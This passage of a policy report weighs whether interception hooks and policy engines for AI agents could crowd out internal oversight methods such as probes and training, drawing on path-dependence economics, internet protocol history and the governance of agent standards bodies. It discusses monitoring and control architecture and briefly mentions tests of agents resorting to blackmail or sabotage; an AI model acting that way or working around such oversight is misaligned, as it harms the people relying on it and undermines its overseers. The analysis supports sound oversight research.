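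Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether participants in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases in which they did. But an experiment cannot reproduce the decades of training and investment that are central to David's explanation. Despite such criticism, Galbraith and Kay (2025) write in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that many economists and business textbooks now almost take lock-in for granted.

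### When lock-in justifies a complaint

Much of the argument comes from using "path dependence" for several different situations. Liebowitz and Margolis divide them into three degrees.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, the industry might settle by chance on one of two equally good hook formats. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. For example, a discovery in 2035 might make activation probes far more reliable than anyone in 2026 had reason to expect. People might then wish they had invested more in probes, even though their earlier decision was sensible.

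Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable mistake, in which somebody knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better and there was a feasible way to bring it about. Suppose deployers in 2026 could see that paying developers for better probes would prevent more harm than spending the same money on another layer of hooks. If each deployer waited for others to pay and the work never happened, the outcome would be third-degree. It would also be third-degree if people failed to make a worthwhile change that was available today.

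Only this last situation supports a complaint about policy, because such a complaint implies that somebody should have acted differently. First-degree path dependence involves no loss. In second-degree path dependence, a regulator would have had no better information than the market, and so no reason to choose differently. A feasible remedy must also be worth its cost, including administration. If coordinating a move to a better standard would cost more than the move would gain, staying put is the efficient choice.

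Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because people can profit from preventing them. In Arthur's example, B's owner could pay the first adopters to accept B's low early payoff, then recover the money from later adopters. The market would still settle on A only if adopters knew little beyond their own immediate payoffs, and somebody else knew B was better but failed to profit from it.

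This argument is weaker for AI oversight than for video recorders. If an agent leaks a customer's data or damages another company's systems, some of the loss falls on people who bought nothing from the developer. A developer that prevented such losses with better internal methods could not charge those people for the benefit, so it may invest too little in the methods even if it knows exactly what they are worth.

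An industry can also make an avoidable mistake when nobody knows which technology is best. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, in which the merits of two technologies are unknown in advance. Each trial improves the technology and reveals something about how good it is. Individual adopters have little reason to run trials that will mostly inform others, while a central planner would count those benefits and might run more. Liebowitz and Margolis classify this as third-degree path dependence, because more experimentation was feasible. For AI oversight, the model suggests that the most plausible complaint is that the industry is learning too little about internal approaches, whether or not they would eventually beat interception.

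The sceptics' evidence also comes from markets where people were free to buy something else. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) write that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". A rule that made interception compulsory would fall outside the setting they studied.

### When an organisation can use both

A more basic problem with applying Arthur's model to AI oversight is that it assumes the technologies compete, by which Arthur means that adopting one "tends to displace or preclude" adopting the other. Unlike a typist, who uses one keyboard at a time, a developer can use training, probes and a policy engine together. Because the model assumes displacement, it cannot settle the dispute over whether interception displaces internal work.

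The worked example can be changed to allow both. Let x be the amount of interception an organisation uses and y the amount of internal work. As before, interception starts with a value of 5, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and internal work starts at 8. (To keep things simple, internal work gains nothing from other adopters.) Each additional unit of either is worth less than the last. The total value to the organisation, after costs, is:

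V = (5 + 0.1·n_A)x + 8y − x²/2 − y²/2 + c·x·y

The cross effect, c, is how much one more unit of interception changes the value of one more unit of internal work. If c is negative, the two are substitutes, which could happen because a policy engine stops some of the bad emails that better training would have prevented. If c is positive, they are complements, for instance because a policy engine can act on a warning from a probe.

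The organisation adds internal work until one more unit is worth nothing, which happens when:

y = 8 + c·x

If c is negative, more interception means less internal work, and if c is positive it means more. The same reasoning for interception gives x = 5 + 0.1·n_A + c·y. Solving the two equations together, for values of c between −1 and 1, gives:

y = [8 + c(5 + 0.1·n_A)] / (1 − c²)

The table compares an organisation that chooses before anyone else has adopted interception with one that chooses after 30 others have.

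| Cross effect (c) | Interception, 0 → 30 earlier adopters | Internal work, 0 → 30 earlier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 → 5.3 | 7.3 → 5.3 |
| 0 | 5 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| +0.5 | 12 → 16 | 14 → 16 |

Interception grows in every row, but internal work shrinks only in the first. In Arthur's version, a lead of 31 was enough to make an S organisation give up internal methods altogether. In this version, even with a cross effect of −0.5, internal work doesn't reach zero until interception has 110 adopters, and it never does if the cross effect is zero or more.

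This result depends on the organisation being able to spend more in total. Suppose it can spend only 16 units and the cross effect is +0.5. Before anyone else adopts interception, its best choice is 7 units of interception and 9 of internal work. After 30 others have adopted it, the best choice is 8 of each. Internal work falls even though interception makes it more valuable, because any increase in interception has to come out of the same 16 units. Something similar could happen if both kinds of work needed the same small group of researchers, at least until more people had trained.

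The model also assumes that one organisation makes both decisions, although deployers and developers often make them separately. When they do, the cross effect depends on what deployers will pay for. If a policy engine makes deployers less concerned about how an AI model behaves on its own, developers lose a commercial reason to improve it. If it makes deployers willing to give agents more responsibility, they may want better-behaved models too. Telling which effect is larger requires evidence about what organisations buy and fund, because the algebra doesn't determine it.

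### Format, practice and neglect

"Lock-in" could refer here to a message format, the practice of interception, or the neglect of alternatives. These kinds of lock-in would have different causes, and one could happen without the others.

The message format (the shared hook names, fields and verdicts) has the clearest network effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, where a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, and OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, are closer precedents.

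Software is easier to convert than railway track, however. Farrell and Simcoe mention both converters and multi-homing, which means using several standards at once. A security company could sell a policy engine that accepts both Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and OWASP's Agent Control Standard, though the two formats might still handle failures differently. But a company stuck with the worse format would not necessarily do less work on internal oversight. The format matters to internal approaches mainly if it makes their results hard to use, for example by having no standard field for a probe's score.

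Interception could last through any number of changes in format. A company that replaced Microsoft's hooks with OWASP's would still need people to write policies and review blocked actions, and would keep the audit routines built around that work. David's account of typists fits lock-in to the practice better than lock-in to the format. A portable format might even strengthen the practice, since companies will be more willing to invest in interception if they know they can change suppliers.

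A practice isn't harmful just because it lasts, though. If the damage interception prevents continues to outweigh its drawbacks, its persistence is at most first-degree path dependence. A company can also improve on interception by adding internal methods while keeping its existing hooks.

The lock-in claim therefore depends on the neglect of alternatives. Arthur describes the mechanism as learning by using. A technology improves as people adopt it, so one that few people adopt stays worse than it could have been. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam in American cars in the late 1890s, and manufacturers then put their efforts into petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded that a steam-powered car could have an engine of about the usual weight and cost no more to fuel. By then, manufacturers had spent seventy years developing petrol engines and had done little work on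 steam.

Liebowitz and Margolis object to this kind of example, which they call "hypothetical path dependence", because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from decades of work they did not do. The same objection applies to the claim that interpretability would have made interception unnecessary if the industry had funded it.

A more modest claim can be checked, because internal methods are already producing results. Anthropic has measured how far its training on reasons reduced bad behaviour, and Google has measured the accuracy and cost of its probes. Developers can use such results to estimate the value of the next project. If they repeatedly passed over projects that they expected to repay their cost, and did so because the money or staff had gone to interception, that would be evidence of third-degree path dependence, whereas low spending alone would not be.

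Arthur considers government funding for promising but less popular technologies as a remedy for neglect, but warns that their eventual value is hard to estimate and that exploring many of them is expensive. Such funding would, however, leave existing hooks in place, and it could begin before anyone knew whether interception or internal methods would prove better.

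## What happened with TCP/IP and OAuth

Interception hooks are software, so the closest comparison is with the protocols that computers use to exchange data and permissions. TCP/IP and OAuth are both old enough that we can see which parts became permanent, which parts engineers could still change, how much effort the repairs took, and whether work on alternatives stopped.

### TCP/IP and its official rival

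The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet of data and passes the packet from network to network until it arrives. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and resends any that went missing. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn worked out the design in the early 1970s.

For much of the 1980s, most governments backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols from the official standards bodies, and expected it to win out over TCP/IP. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, dates the plan for OSI to the late 1970s. Even the US government required federal agencies to buy OSI-capable products from 1990, though they could comply without ever switching the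 software on. It dropped the rule in 1995.

TCP/IP came free with the version of Unix that most universities ran, while OSI's committees tended to write specifications first and try to build them later. Chiappa (2013), in a post to an internet history mailing list, thought Russell had written too much in his article about the standards process and too little about TCP/IP's head start. People join a network to communicate, so they prefer the one with more people on it, which is the increasing return in Arthur's model.

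Despite the head start, the contest was still open in 1992, when the board that oversaw the internet's architecture picked an OSI protocol, CLNP, to succeed IP. Crocker (2013) disputes Russell's account of that year. He was on the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards. He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits, but the board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates, and they rebelled.

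OSI then collapsed as a complete rival to TCP/IP. Among these precedents, it is the clearest case of an alternative losing investment. Parts of it survived in TCP/IP networks. Many large internet providers still use an OSI routing protocol called IS-IS, and the certificates that identify secure websites follow a format from a related family of standards.

### Security as an extra layer

The original TCP/IP had no encryption, so any network along the route could read a packet's contents. IP also did not check that the sender's address was genuine.

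The repair that most people use came from Netscape, which wanted people to shop through its web browser. Few would do so if strangers could read their card numbers. According to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*, one engineer designed and built the first released version of SSL, Netscape's encryption protocol, in about three months. It shipped in March 1995. SSL encrypts data before handing it to TCP, so nobody had to change TCP or the routers. A third version fixed flaws in the protocol. The IETF then took it over, renamed it TLS, and revised it repeatedly before fully rewriting it as TLS 1.3 in 2018.

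Encryption still spread slowly, and as late as 2016 it protected only about half of web page loads. It also didn't fix every flaw in the protocols beneath it. Attackers can still forge sender addresses when they flood a target with traffic.

Investment in security therefore grew after TCP/IP won, which was possible because IP standardizes a packet's header and leaves its contents open. The `annotations` field in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is similarly open and could hold a probe's score. But packet contents had been open for two decades before SSL encrypted them, and it took a company with sales at stake to develop SSL. A field for internal evidence will stay empty unless somebody has a comparable reason to supply it.

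### Twenty-eight years of IPv6

The address format was much harder to change than the contents of packets. IP version 4, which most of the internet used for decades, uses 32-bit addresses, so it has only about 4.3 billion of them. Version 6, which the IETF designed in 1998, uses 128-bit addresses, which removes the shortage for any practical purpose.

A device that uses only IPv6 cannot talk directly to one that uses only IPv4. Anyone who moved to IPv6 early therefore had to run both protocols or pay for translation, and gained little until others moved too. This is close to Farrell and Saloner's account, in which the first to switch bear most of the burden. A cheap workaround also made the move much less urgent. A home router can share one IPv4 address among all the devices in a house by rewriting the addresses on their packets.

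Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6, as measured by Google, reached 50% for the first time on 28 March 2026. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, takes this as a sign that the protocol is mature. APNIC's own measurements put worldwide use at 43%. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, also gets an average of 43% across several sources, with France at 73%, India at 72%, Spain at 10% and Egypt at 4%.

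These figures mostly count people reaching popular websites. Bush (2026), a network engineer, replied to a celebratory mailing-list post that they reflect "us humans looking at youtube". At the Seattle Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to each other, IPv6 accounted for about 10% of traffic. One exchange doesn't represent the whole internet, but the gap shows that a new protocol can reach half of users while the older one still carries most of the traffic in some places.

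Moving from IPv4 to IPv6 has meant running both protocols at once for nearly three decades, while companies buy and sell the old addresses. Engineers kept working on IPv6 throughout, so the entrenched format delayed the use of its replacement far more than its development. The equivalent in AI oversight would be probes that work well in a laboratory but that few deployers can plug in.

### OAuth drops its signatures

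OAuth lets one application use another on someone's behalf without their password. Suppose a budgeting service needs to read a customer's bank transactions. The bank asks the customer to log in and approve, then gives the service an access token, a string of characters that works only for the permissions the customer granted. This was a large improvement on giving the service the bank password.

In OAuth 1.0, from 2007, the application also had to sign each request. It computed a short code from the request's details and a secret, and the server repeated the computation to check the code. Someone who stole the token but not the secret could not use it. Programmers disliked the scheme because both sides had to arrange and encode the details identically, and one misplaced character made the signature fail.

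OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in October 2012, made bearer tokens the usual way to authorize access. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, like cash. TLS protects the token while it travels, but not if it leaks from a log file or the application sends it to the wrong server.

Eran Hammer, the lead editor of the OAuth 2.0 specification, resigned three months before publication and took his name off it. The blog Financial Cryptography reproduces the opening of his explanation, which calls the result "a bad protocol" after three years and more than two dozen drafts. He blamed "a thousand cuts" rather than any single incident. One problem was a split between people building for the web, who wanted something simple, and large business vendors, who wanted something they could adapt to every customer. Another was security. Sporny (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, quotes Hammer's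 objection that the new version "got rid of all signatures and cryptography at the protocol level" and relied entirely on TLS. Hammer expected major security failures within a couple of years and "another hated protocol you are stuck with".

His colleagues saw it differently. Tschofenig (2012) wrote on an IETF mailing list that an editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with him about some design decisions, particularly one on security, and that this was nothing unusual. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, a rebuttal of an article by Hammer, argues that OAuth 2.0 already dealt with the attacks he described, but leaves open whether a second layer of protection behind TLS would be worth having.

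Hammer's forecast was only moderately accurate. The best-known attack using OAuth came in 2017, when an application posing as Google Docs targeted about a million Gmail users and asked them for access to their email. Signatures would not have stopped it, because users approved the attacker's application, which could have signed its requests.

### Thirteen years of repairs

Hammer was closer to right about being stuck. *Fixing OAuth 2.0 with OpenID Connect* (2016) includes an exasperated contributor's complaint that he could not understand why a standard way to bind tokens to their owners was taking so long when his own team had already built one. The IETF published a version using certificates in 2020 and a lighter one, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in 2023.

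DPoP brings signatures back as an option. The application creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. The server ties the token to the matching public key. With every request, the application sends a short signed statement giving the type of request, its destination and the time. A thief who has the token but lacks the private key cannot produce the statement. Unlike OAuth 1.0, DPoP does not sign the whole request.

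Users with the strictest security requirements adopted the fix first. Engvall (2025) notes that FAPI 2.0, a version of OAuth for banking and other sensitive uses, requires either DPoP or the certificate method, so critics who describe OAuth as dependent on plain bearer tokens are out of date. Elsewhere the requirement is weaker. In January 2025 the IETF collected its security advice in RFC 9700, part of the numbered series in which it publishes its standards. By March 2026, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) was in draft, extending that advice to attacks discovered since.

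OAuth 2.1 is meant to merge the repairs into one specification. The September 2026 draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, makes several changes:

- It drops two ways of getting a token, including one in which the user gives the application a password.
- It requires a check, known as PKCE, that stops an attacker from redeeming a stolen approval code.
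- It requires an exact match between the address where the server sends the user back and one the application has registered.
- It bans tokens in web addresses, where logs and browser histories tend to keep them.

The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends that servers bind tokens to their owners but does not require it, so an ordinary bearer token still complies. Servers that support both OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 must still accept one obsolete parameter from older applications, even though PKCE now prevents the attack it guarded against. The working group hopes to send the draft for final approval in December 2026.

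By November 2025 the OAuth working group had published 33 RFCs and had 14 more drafts in progress. *The Cambrian Explosion of OAuth and OpenID Specifications* (self-issued.info, 2025) includes complaints from people who build these systems, one of which is that "implementing even simple new things means fitting into spaghetti." OAuth's openness let engineers repair it without replacing it, but also gave them many partly overlapping ways to do so.

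### The successor that few people use

The IETF did try a fresh design. Richer and Imbault's *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)*, published as RFC 9635 in October 2024, describes a protocol that delegates access much as OAuth does but does not have to stay compatible with it. Willison, in *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)*, calls it "effectively OAuth 3" and says its most interesting feature is that an application need not register with a server in advance. The application can present a key in its first request and use that key to identify itself from then on.

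Willison also noticed that two of the example implementations had received no new code for more than four years. That is weak evidence about adoption, but GNAP, like IPv6, gives an application no benefit until the servers it needs support the protocol. OAuth kept improving in the meantime, which left fewer reasons to switch.

OAuth's dominance did not stop the IETF from spending four years designing an alternative, GNAP, but GNAP lacks users.

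### MCP meets clients nobody has registered

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, needed a way for users to authorise access, and its designers chose OAuth, which programmers already knew and many services already ran. But OAuth was developed on the assumption that an application's maker would register beforehand with each service on its website. That is manageable for an application that connects to Google and GitHub, but an MCP client may connect to a server that did not exist when the client shipped, so its maker could not have registered with that server in advance.

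*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), a proposal also known as SEP-991, explains why the existing options for registering clients did not work. Users could register the client themselves, but then had to copy credentials by hand. Dynamic Client Registration, an OAuth extension, let the client register itself on first contact, but every server then had to maintain an ever-growing database of clients and trust each client's description of itself.

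Their solution uses a web address as the client's identity:

1. The client's maker puts a small file on its website, giving the client's name and the addresses where a server may send users back after they approve.
2. The client gives the server the address of this file as its ID.
3. The server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the file's address and that the return address is on the list.
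4. The server shows the user the client's name and asks for approval.

A server can now accept any client, or only those from domains it trusts, without prior contact. But a malicious program on the user's own computer can still impersonate a genuine client that runs there. It gives the address of the genuine client's file and listens on the same local port, and the user sees the genuine client's name on the approval screen. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge this, and note that Dynamic Client Registration has the same problem. They also worried that another option would make a confusing system worse.

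The November 2025 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommended the change, four months after it was proposed. By July 2026, MCP's *Client Registration* (2026) had marked Dynamic Client Registration as deprecated, though clients can still fall back on it when a server supports nothing newer. The OAuth group also adopted the underlying draft, according to slides from the IETF's *Client ID Metadata Document*, which list MCP among the reasons for it.

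GNAP had removed the need for advance registration nine months before SEP-991, yet it is not among the four alternatives that Carleton and Parecki considered. They may have had good reasons, since a server cannot determine from an unknown client's key who made the client. Still, this looks like the way lock-in usually works in software. People with a problem to solve started from what they already had, although nobody had banned the alternative or cut its funding.

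Signed requests may return. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every agent its own cryptographic key to sign its requests, without advance registration. Hardt took over as editor of OAuth 2.0 when Hammer left, and published it without signatures. The new proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted.

### Devices that inspect traffic

The closest precedent for a policy engine is a middlebox, a device between two computers that reads, changes or blocks their traffic. Examples include firewalls and the proxies that companies and schools use to screen web traffic. By the 2010s, middleboxes were common enough to obstruct changes to the protocols they inspected.

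A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on a version and on encryption keys. Many middleboxes read the handshake, and their makers had assumed it would always look roughly as it did in TLS 1.2. When browser makers began to test TLS 1.3, some of these devices dropped connections they did not recognise. Early in 2017 Google turned on a draft version in Chrome, but turned it off after Chromebooks in a Maryland school district lost their connections because of a Blue Coat proxy.

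The two computers at either end supported the new version, or could have fallen back to the old one. The fault lay with equipment between them that neither controlled, so the designers disguised TLS 1.3 as its predecessor. The final standard, RFC 8446, uses several tricks:

- The main version field still gives the number for TLS 1.2. The real version goes in an extension that older devices ignore.
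- The client can send an ID for an earlier session that never existed, and the server repeats it back.
- Both sides can send a message that announced the start of encryption in TLS 1.2. In TLS 1.3 it does nothing.

To a middlebox, the TLS 1.3 handshake looks like two computers resuming a TLS 1.2 session. The disguise worked, and TLS 1.3 came into wide use, but every later version has to keep fields that contain false information.

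Companies that had invested in inspecting traffic also tried to preserve that ability. Some banks and other large companies recorded their internal traffic and decrypted it later with a stored key, to investigate faults and fraud. TLS 1.3 removed the method that made this possible, because anyone who stole the key could decrypt years of past traffic too. The companies asked the IETF to keep the method, and the IETF refused. They then turned to the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, which in 2018 published a variant of TLS 1.3 that let them carry on.

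QUIC, which the IETF standardised in 2021 and which now carries much web traffic, avoids the problem by giving middleboxes less to read. It encrypts nearly all the control information, such as packet numbers and acknowledgements, that TCP leaves in the open. Google had learned the value of this when it changed one unencrypted bit in an early version and a firewall began dropping its users' packets. The IETF also specified the few features that every future version of QUIC must share, so middlebox makers know what they can rely on.

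Networks can still block QUIC, and browsers then fall back to TCP. Some firewall makers have advised their customers to block QUIC because TCP is easier to inspect.

Interception hooks should cause less accidental obstruction than middleboxes did. A middlebox has to infer the meaning of a protocol designed without it in mind, whereas a hook has defined fields and a version number, and the host is built to call it. The risk is that the fields are designed around a particular kind of tool call. Microsoft's email rule works only if the agent calls a tool named `send_email`. If agents increasingly work by moving a mouse, the same hook might receive only a click at certain coordinates. Companies with thousands of policies could then press the makers of agents to keep the old kind of tool call, even if the new kind worked better.

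The history of middleboxes is evidence against the claim about displaced investment. Work on encryption accelerated even though inspection was widespread and profitable. A few companies, Google above all, controlled both popular browsers and popular websites and had their own reasons to pay for that work. AI developers are in a similar position because they can improve their models without a deployer's permission or funding.

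### Wiretapping and the standards bodies

In 1999 the IETF debated whether to build wiretapping functions into its protocols, because some governments required telephone companies to provide them. In RFC 2804, published in 2000, it decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. It took no position on whether wiretapping was right. Its reasons were practical: laws differ between countries while the protocols are the same everywhere, and an interception function makes a protocol more complex and so less secure.

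Telephone standards bodies, by contrast, wrote interception into their standards. A 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, required carriers to make their networks tappable, and industry groups wrote a standard for doing it. ETSI defined an interface for handing intercepted calls to the police, and 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks, has specified lawful interception for each generation of the technology.

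The radio systems, switches and message formats have all changed several times since then, but interception has survived every change because the law required it. It is the best example among these precedents of a practice outlasting its formats.

Building interception into phone networks also created a target for intruders. In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had entered several carriers' networks and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. A policy engine that receives prompts, tool arguments and session histories, and that can alter an agent's actions, would attract intruders for similar reasons.

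The IETF's refusal to include wiretapping in its standards did not keep it off the internet. Cisco published its own interception design in 2004, and American regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband providers the following year. An AI standards body that declined to define interception hooks would probably have the same limited effect, because vendors would define them instead. The ethical question is different, because RFC 2804 was about third parties listening to people without their knowledge, while a deployer that checks its own agent is watching software it is responsible for. However, users' messages pass through the same hooks.

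### Two standards that went quickly

Computers on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, used a protocol called NCP for over a decade before moving to TCP/IP. In November 1981 the network's managers published a plan to end NCP's use on 1 January 1983. During 1982 they switched it off for short periods to show stragglers that they were serious. The move to TCP/IP was complete within months of the deadline, apart from some late exceptions. The network had only a few hundred computers, and its managers could refuse to carry the old protocol.

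The second case, the retirement of SHA-1, involved far more people. Website certificates carry a digital signature, and in 2014 most of these signatures depended on a function called SHA-1. Cryptographers had known since 2005 that it was weaker than intended, but certificate sellers and website owners had little reason to replace it quickly. Then the main browser makers set dates after which their browsers would show warnings for SHA-1 certificates and eventually reject them. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017, a month before researchers demonstrated the first practical attack on SHA-1.

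In both cases, somebody could penalize those who did not switch. Nobody could do that for IPv6, because thousands of networks make their own decisions and any site that dropped IPv4 would lose visitors. The replacement for SHA-1 also worked within the existing certificate format, so site owners only had to install a new certificate.

If a few companies made most of the software that runs agents, they could retire a hook format the way SHA-1 was retired. They could announce a date and then stop calling the old hooks. Ending the practice of interception would be harder, because customers, auditors and regulators who had come to expect it would also have to agree.

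### Where the analogy breaks down

TCP/IP and OSI did the same job, as do IPv4 and IPv6, and OAuth and GNAP. A computer may run both protocols in a pair for a while, but once everybody uses one, the other adds almost nothing. Interception and internal approaches such as interpretability overlap only in part, so a company that has one still has some use for the other. What happened to OSI is therefore a poor basis for predicting what will happen to interpretability.

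Encryption and middleboxes are a closer analogy, because they are different kinds of protection that coexist. But they conflict in a way that interception and internal approaches need not. Stronger encryption leaves a middlebox with less to inspect, whereas training a model better does not change what a policy engine can inspect.

These histories are also better evidence about adoption than about investment. They show when protocols spread and when standards bodies published fixes. Nobody recorded the projects that engineers never started because OAuth or TCP/IP already existed, and projects of that kind are the ones that matter for the question about AI oversight.

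## Who writes the interception standards

Hook standards will carry evidence from inside a model only if someone with influence over the standards wants them to. So far, most of the people writing these standards work for security companies, businesses that use agents, or technology companies that make agent software.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many open-source projects, launched the new foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, and each gave it a project. OpenAI describes it as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation.

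A company's say in the foundation depends on what it pays. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation offered four tiers, with these prices for companies that already belonged to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Price | What a member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A chance to compete for one board seat that all gold members share |
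| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | A place in working groups, and the right to propose or chair them |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | A place in the community and the right to propose working groups, but no vote |

The platinum tier is limited to eight members and is full. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the price above, their fees total $2.8 million.

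These companies also supply the whole technical committee, one person each. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that the committee sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Anyone can watch its meetings. Nalley works at AWS and chairs the governing board. By July, an Anthropic employee chaired the technical committee and a Microsoft employee was co-chair.

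Within days of the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticized the arrangement as "a pay for access model" on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge, and pointed out that such fees mostly pay for administrative staff.

Membership has grown from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 190 in May, 247 in August and 305 on 22 October. The new members have not changed the balance on the board, where all the gold members still share one seat, held by Shopify.

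However, each project's maintainers, not the board, decide what goes into its standard. In October, for example, Anthropic gave the foundation Agent Skills, a format for folders of instructions that teach an agent a particular task. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) explains that engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain it as individuals, and that anyone can contribute without joining the foundation. Platinum members therefore have more influence over which projects the foundation accepts and how it spends its money than over the fields in any one specification, unless their own employees maintain it.

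### Seven working groups and ten projects

The foundation's working groups study problems that cut across its projects. These were their subjects and leaders in May 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*:

| Group | Subjects | Employers of chair and co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Managing failures and recovering from them | Cisco, Diagrid |
| Agentic commerce | Negotiation and payment by agents | Shopify, OpenAI |
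| Governance, risk and regulatory alignment | Classifying risks, mapping laws such as the EU AI Act | IBM, JPMorgan Chase |
| Identity and trust | How agents prove who they are and pass on permissions | IBM, SAP |
| Observability and traceability | Tracing, audits and shared metrics | Cisco, Datadog |
| Security and privacy | Secure design, testing by simulated attack | Runlayer, Google |
| Workflows and process integration | Handing work over in long business processes | Diagrid, Workato |

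None of the groups covers interpretability or training-time alignment. The observability group's listed work is about following an agent's actions across systems and reconstructing them afterwards, although its aim of making agents' behaviour "observable, explainable, and traceable" sounds closest to those topics. By August the foundation had added only a project to maintain a shared glossary and a map of the field.

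In February, Nalley wrote that platinum members chaired all the groups. Three months later, none of them chaired a group, although OpenAI and Google had co-chairs. The eight companies evidently don't insist on running every group, but the groups can only make proposals, which go to the governing board and the technical committee.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had grown from three projects to ten in its first year. Besides MCP and Agent Skills, they are:

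- AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents
- Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks
- goose, an open-source agent
- agentgateway and Agent Router, which route traffic between agents, models and tools
- Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to models from different developers
- OpenSandbox, which runs agents in isolated environments
- OpenEnv, a framework for building the environments in which agents train

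The two gateways are natural places to put a policy engine. None of the ten projects deals with interpretability, but OpenEnv concerns training. It standardises environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for doing well. Its contributors, who include people at Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta, describe its purpose as teaching agents capabilities. Although they didn't build it for safety testing, a safety team could probably use the same format to share tests of whether an agent will resort to blackmail or sabotage. OpenEnv's inclusion also shows that the foundation will accept a project about training if somebody brings one.

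The foundation has no separate project for interception hooks either. Its only hook design is the interceptor proposal within MCP.

### MCP's interceptors

Companies that use agents lead the Interceptors Working Group. Its charter on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) site names four initial leads, three from the financial data company Bloomberg and one from the Danish investment bank Saxo Bank. The leads can decide which proposals to discuss first and can close proposals within the group's scope. Technical design requires consensus in the group. MCP's core maintainers must then approve any change to the MCP specification, and a change that would break existing software also needs wider review. The group can't extend its scope without the core maintainers' approval.

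Some of those maintainers work for AI developers. Paul Carleton, who co-wrote the proposal on registering MCP clients, and David Soria Parra, MCP's lead maintainer, work at Anthropic. Nick Cooper works at OpenAI and sits on the foundation's governing board. So Bloomberg and Saxo Bank can draft a standard for interception, but they need the agreement of people whose employers build the models.

The charter puts the internal workings of hooks in particular clients, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, outside the group's scope. Anthropic can therefore support the shared interface and still decide how hooks run inside its agent.

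Other extensions to MCP have moved faster than the interceptor proposal, which dates from November 2025 and was still open in May. One of them, MCP Apps, lets a tool display charts and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and it launched on 26 January 2026 with support in ChatGPT and Claude. MCP Apps had a head start because it drew on software that OpenAI and outside programmers had already built. Still, a proposal probably advances more easily when the companies that make the most popular clients want it for their own products.

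### Standards that began in companies

Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, coordinated the launch of the Agent Control Standard (OWASP) in May 2026. Lambros is Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, and Bargury is its co-founder and chief technology officer. They announced the standard during a conference whose agenda Zenity had published. The Business Wire press release says that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the specification. It also presents the standard as a way to implement the EU AI Act's oversight requirements, which would appeal to the compliance departments that buy products like Zenity's.

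The standard has since moved to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which is nonprofit and well known in security. How much the move reduces Zenity's influence depends on who reviews changes from now on. Other vendors, such as Pillar Security, have also contributed to the standard.

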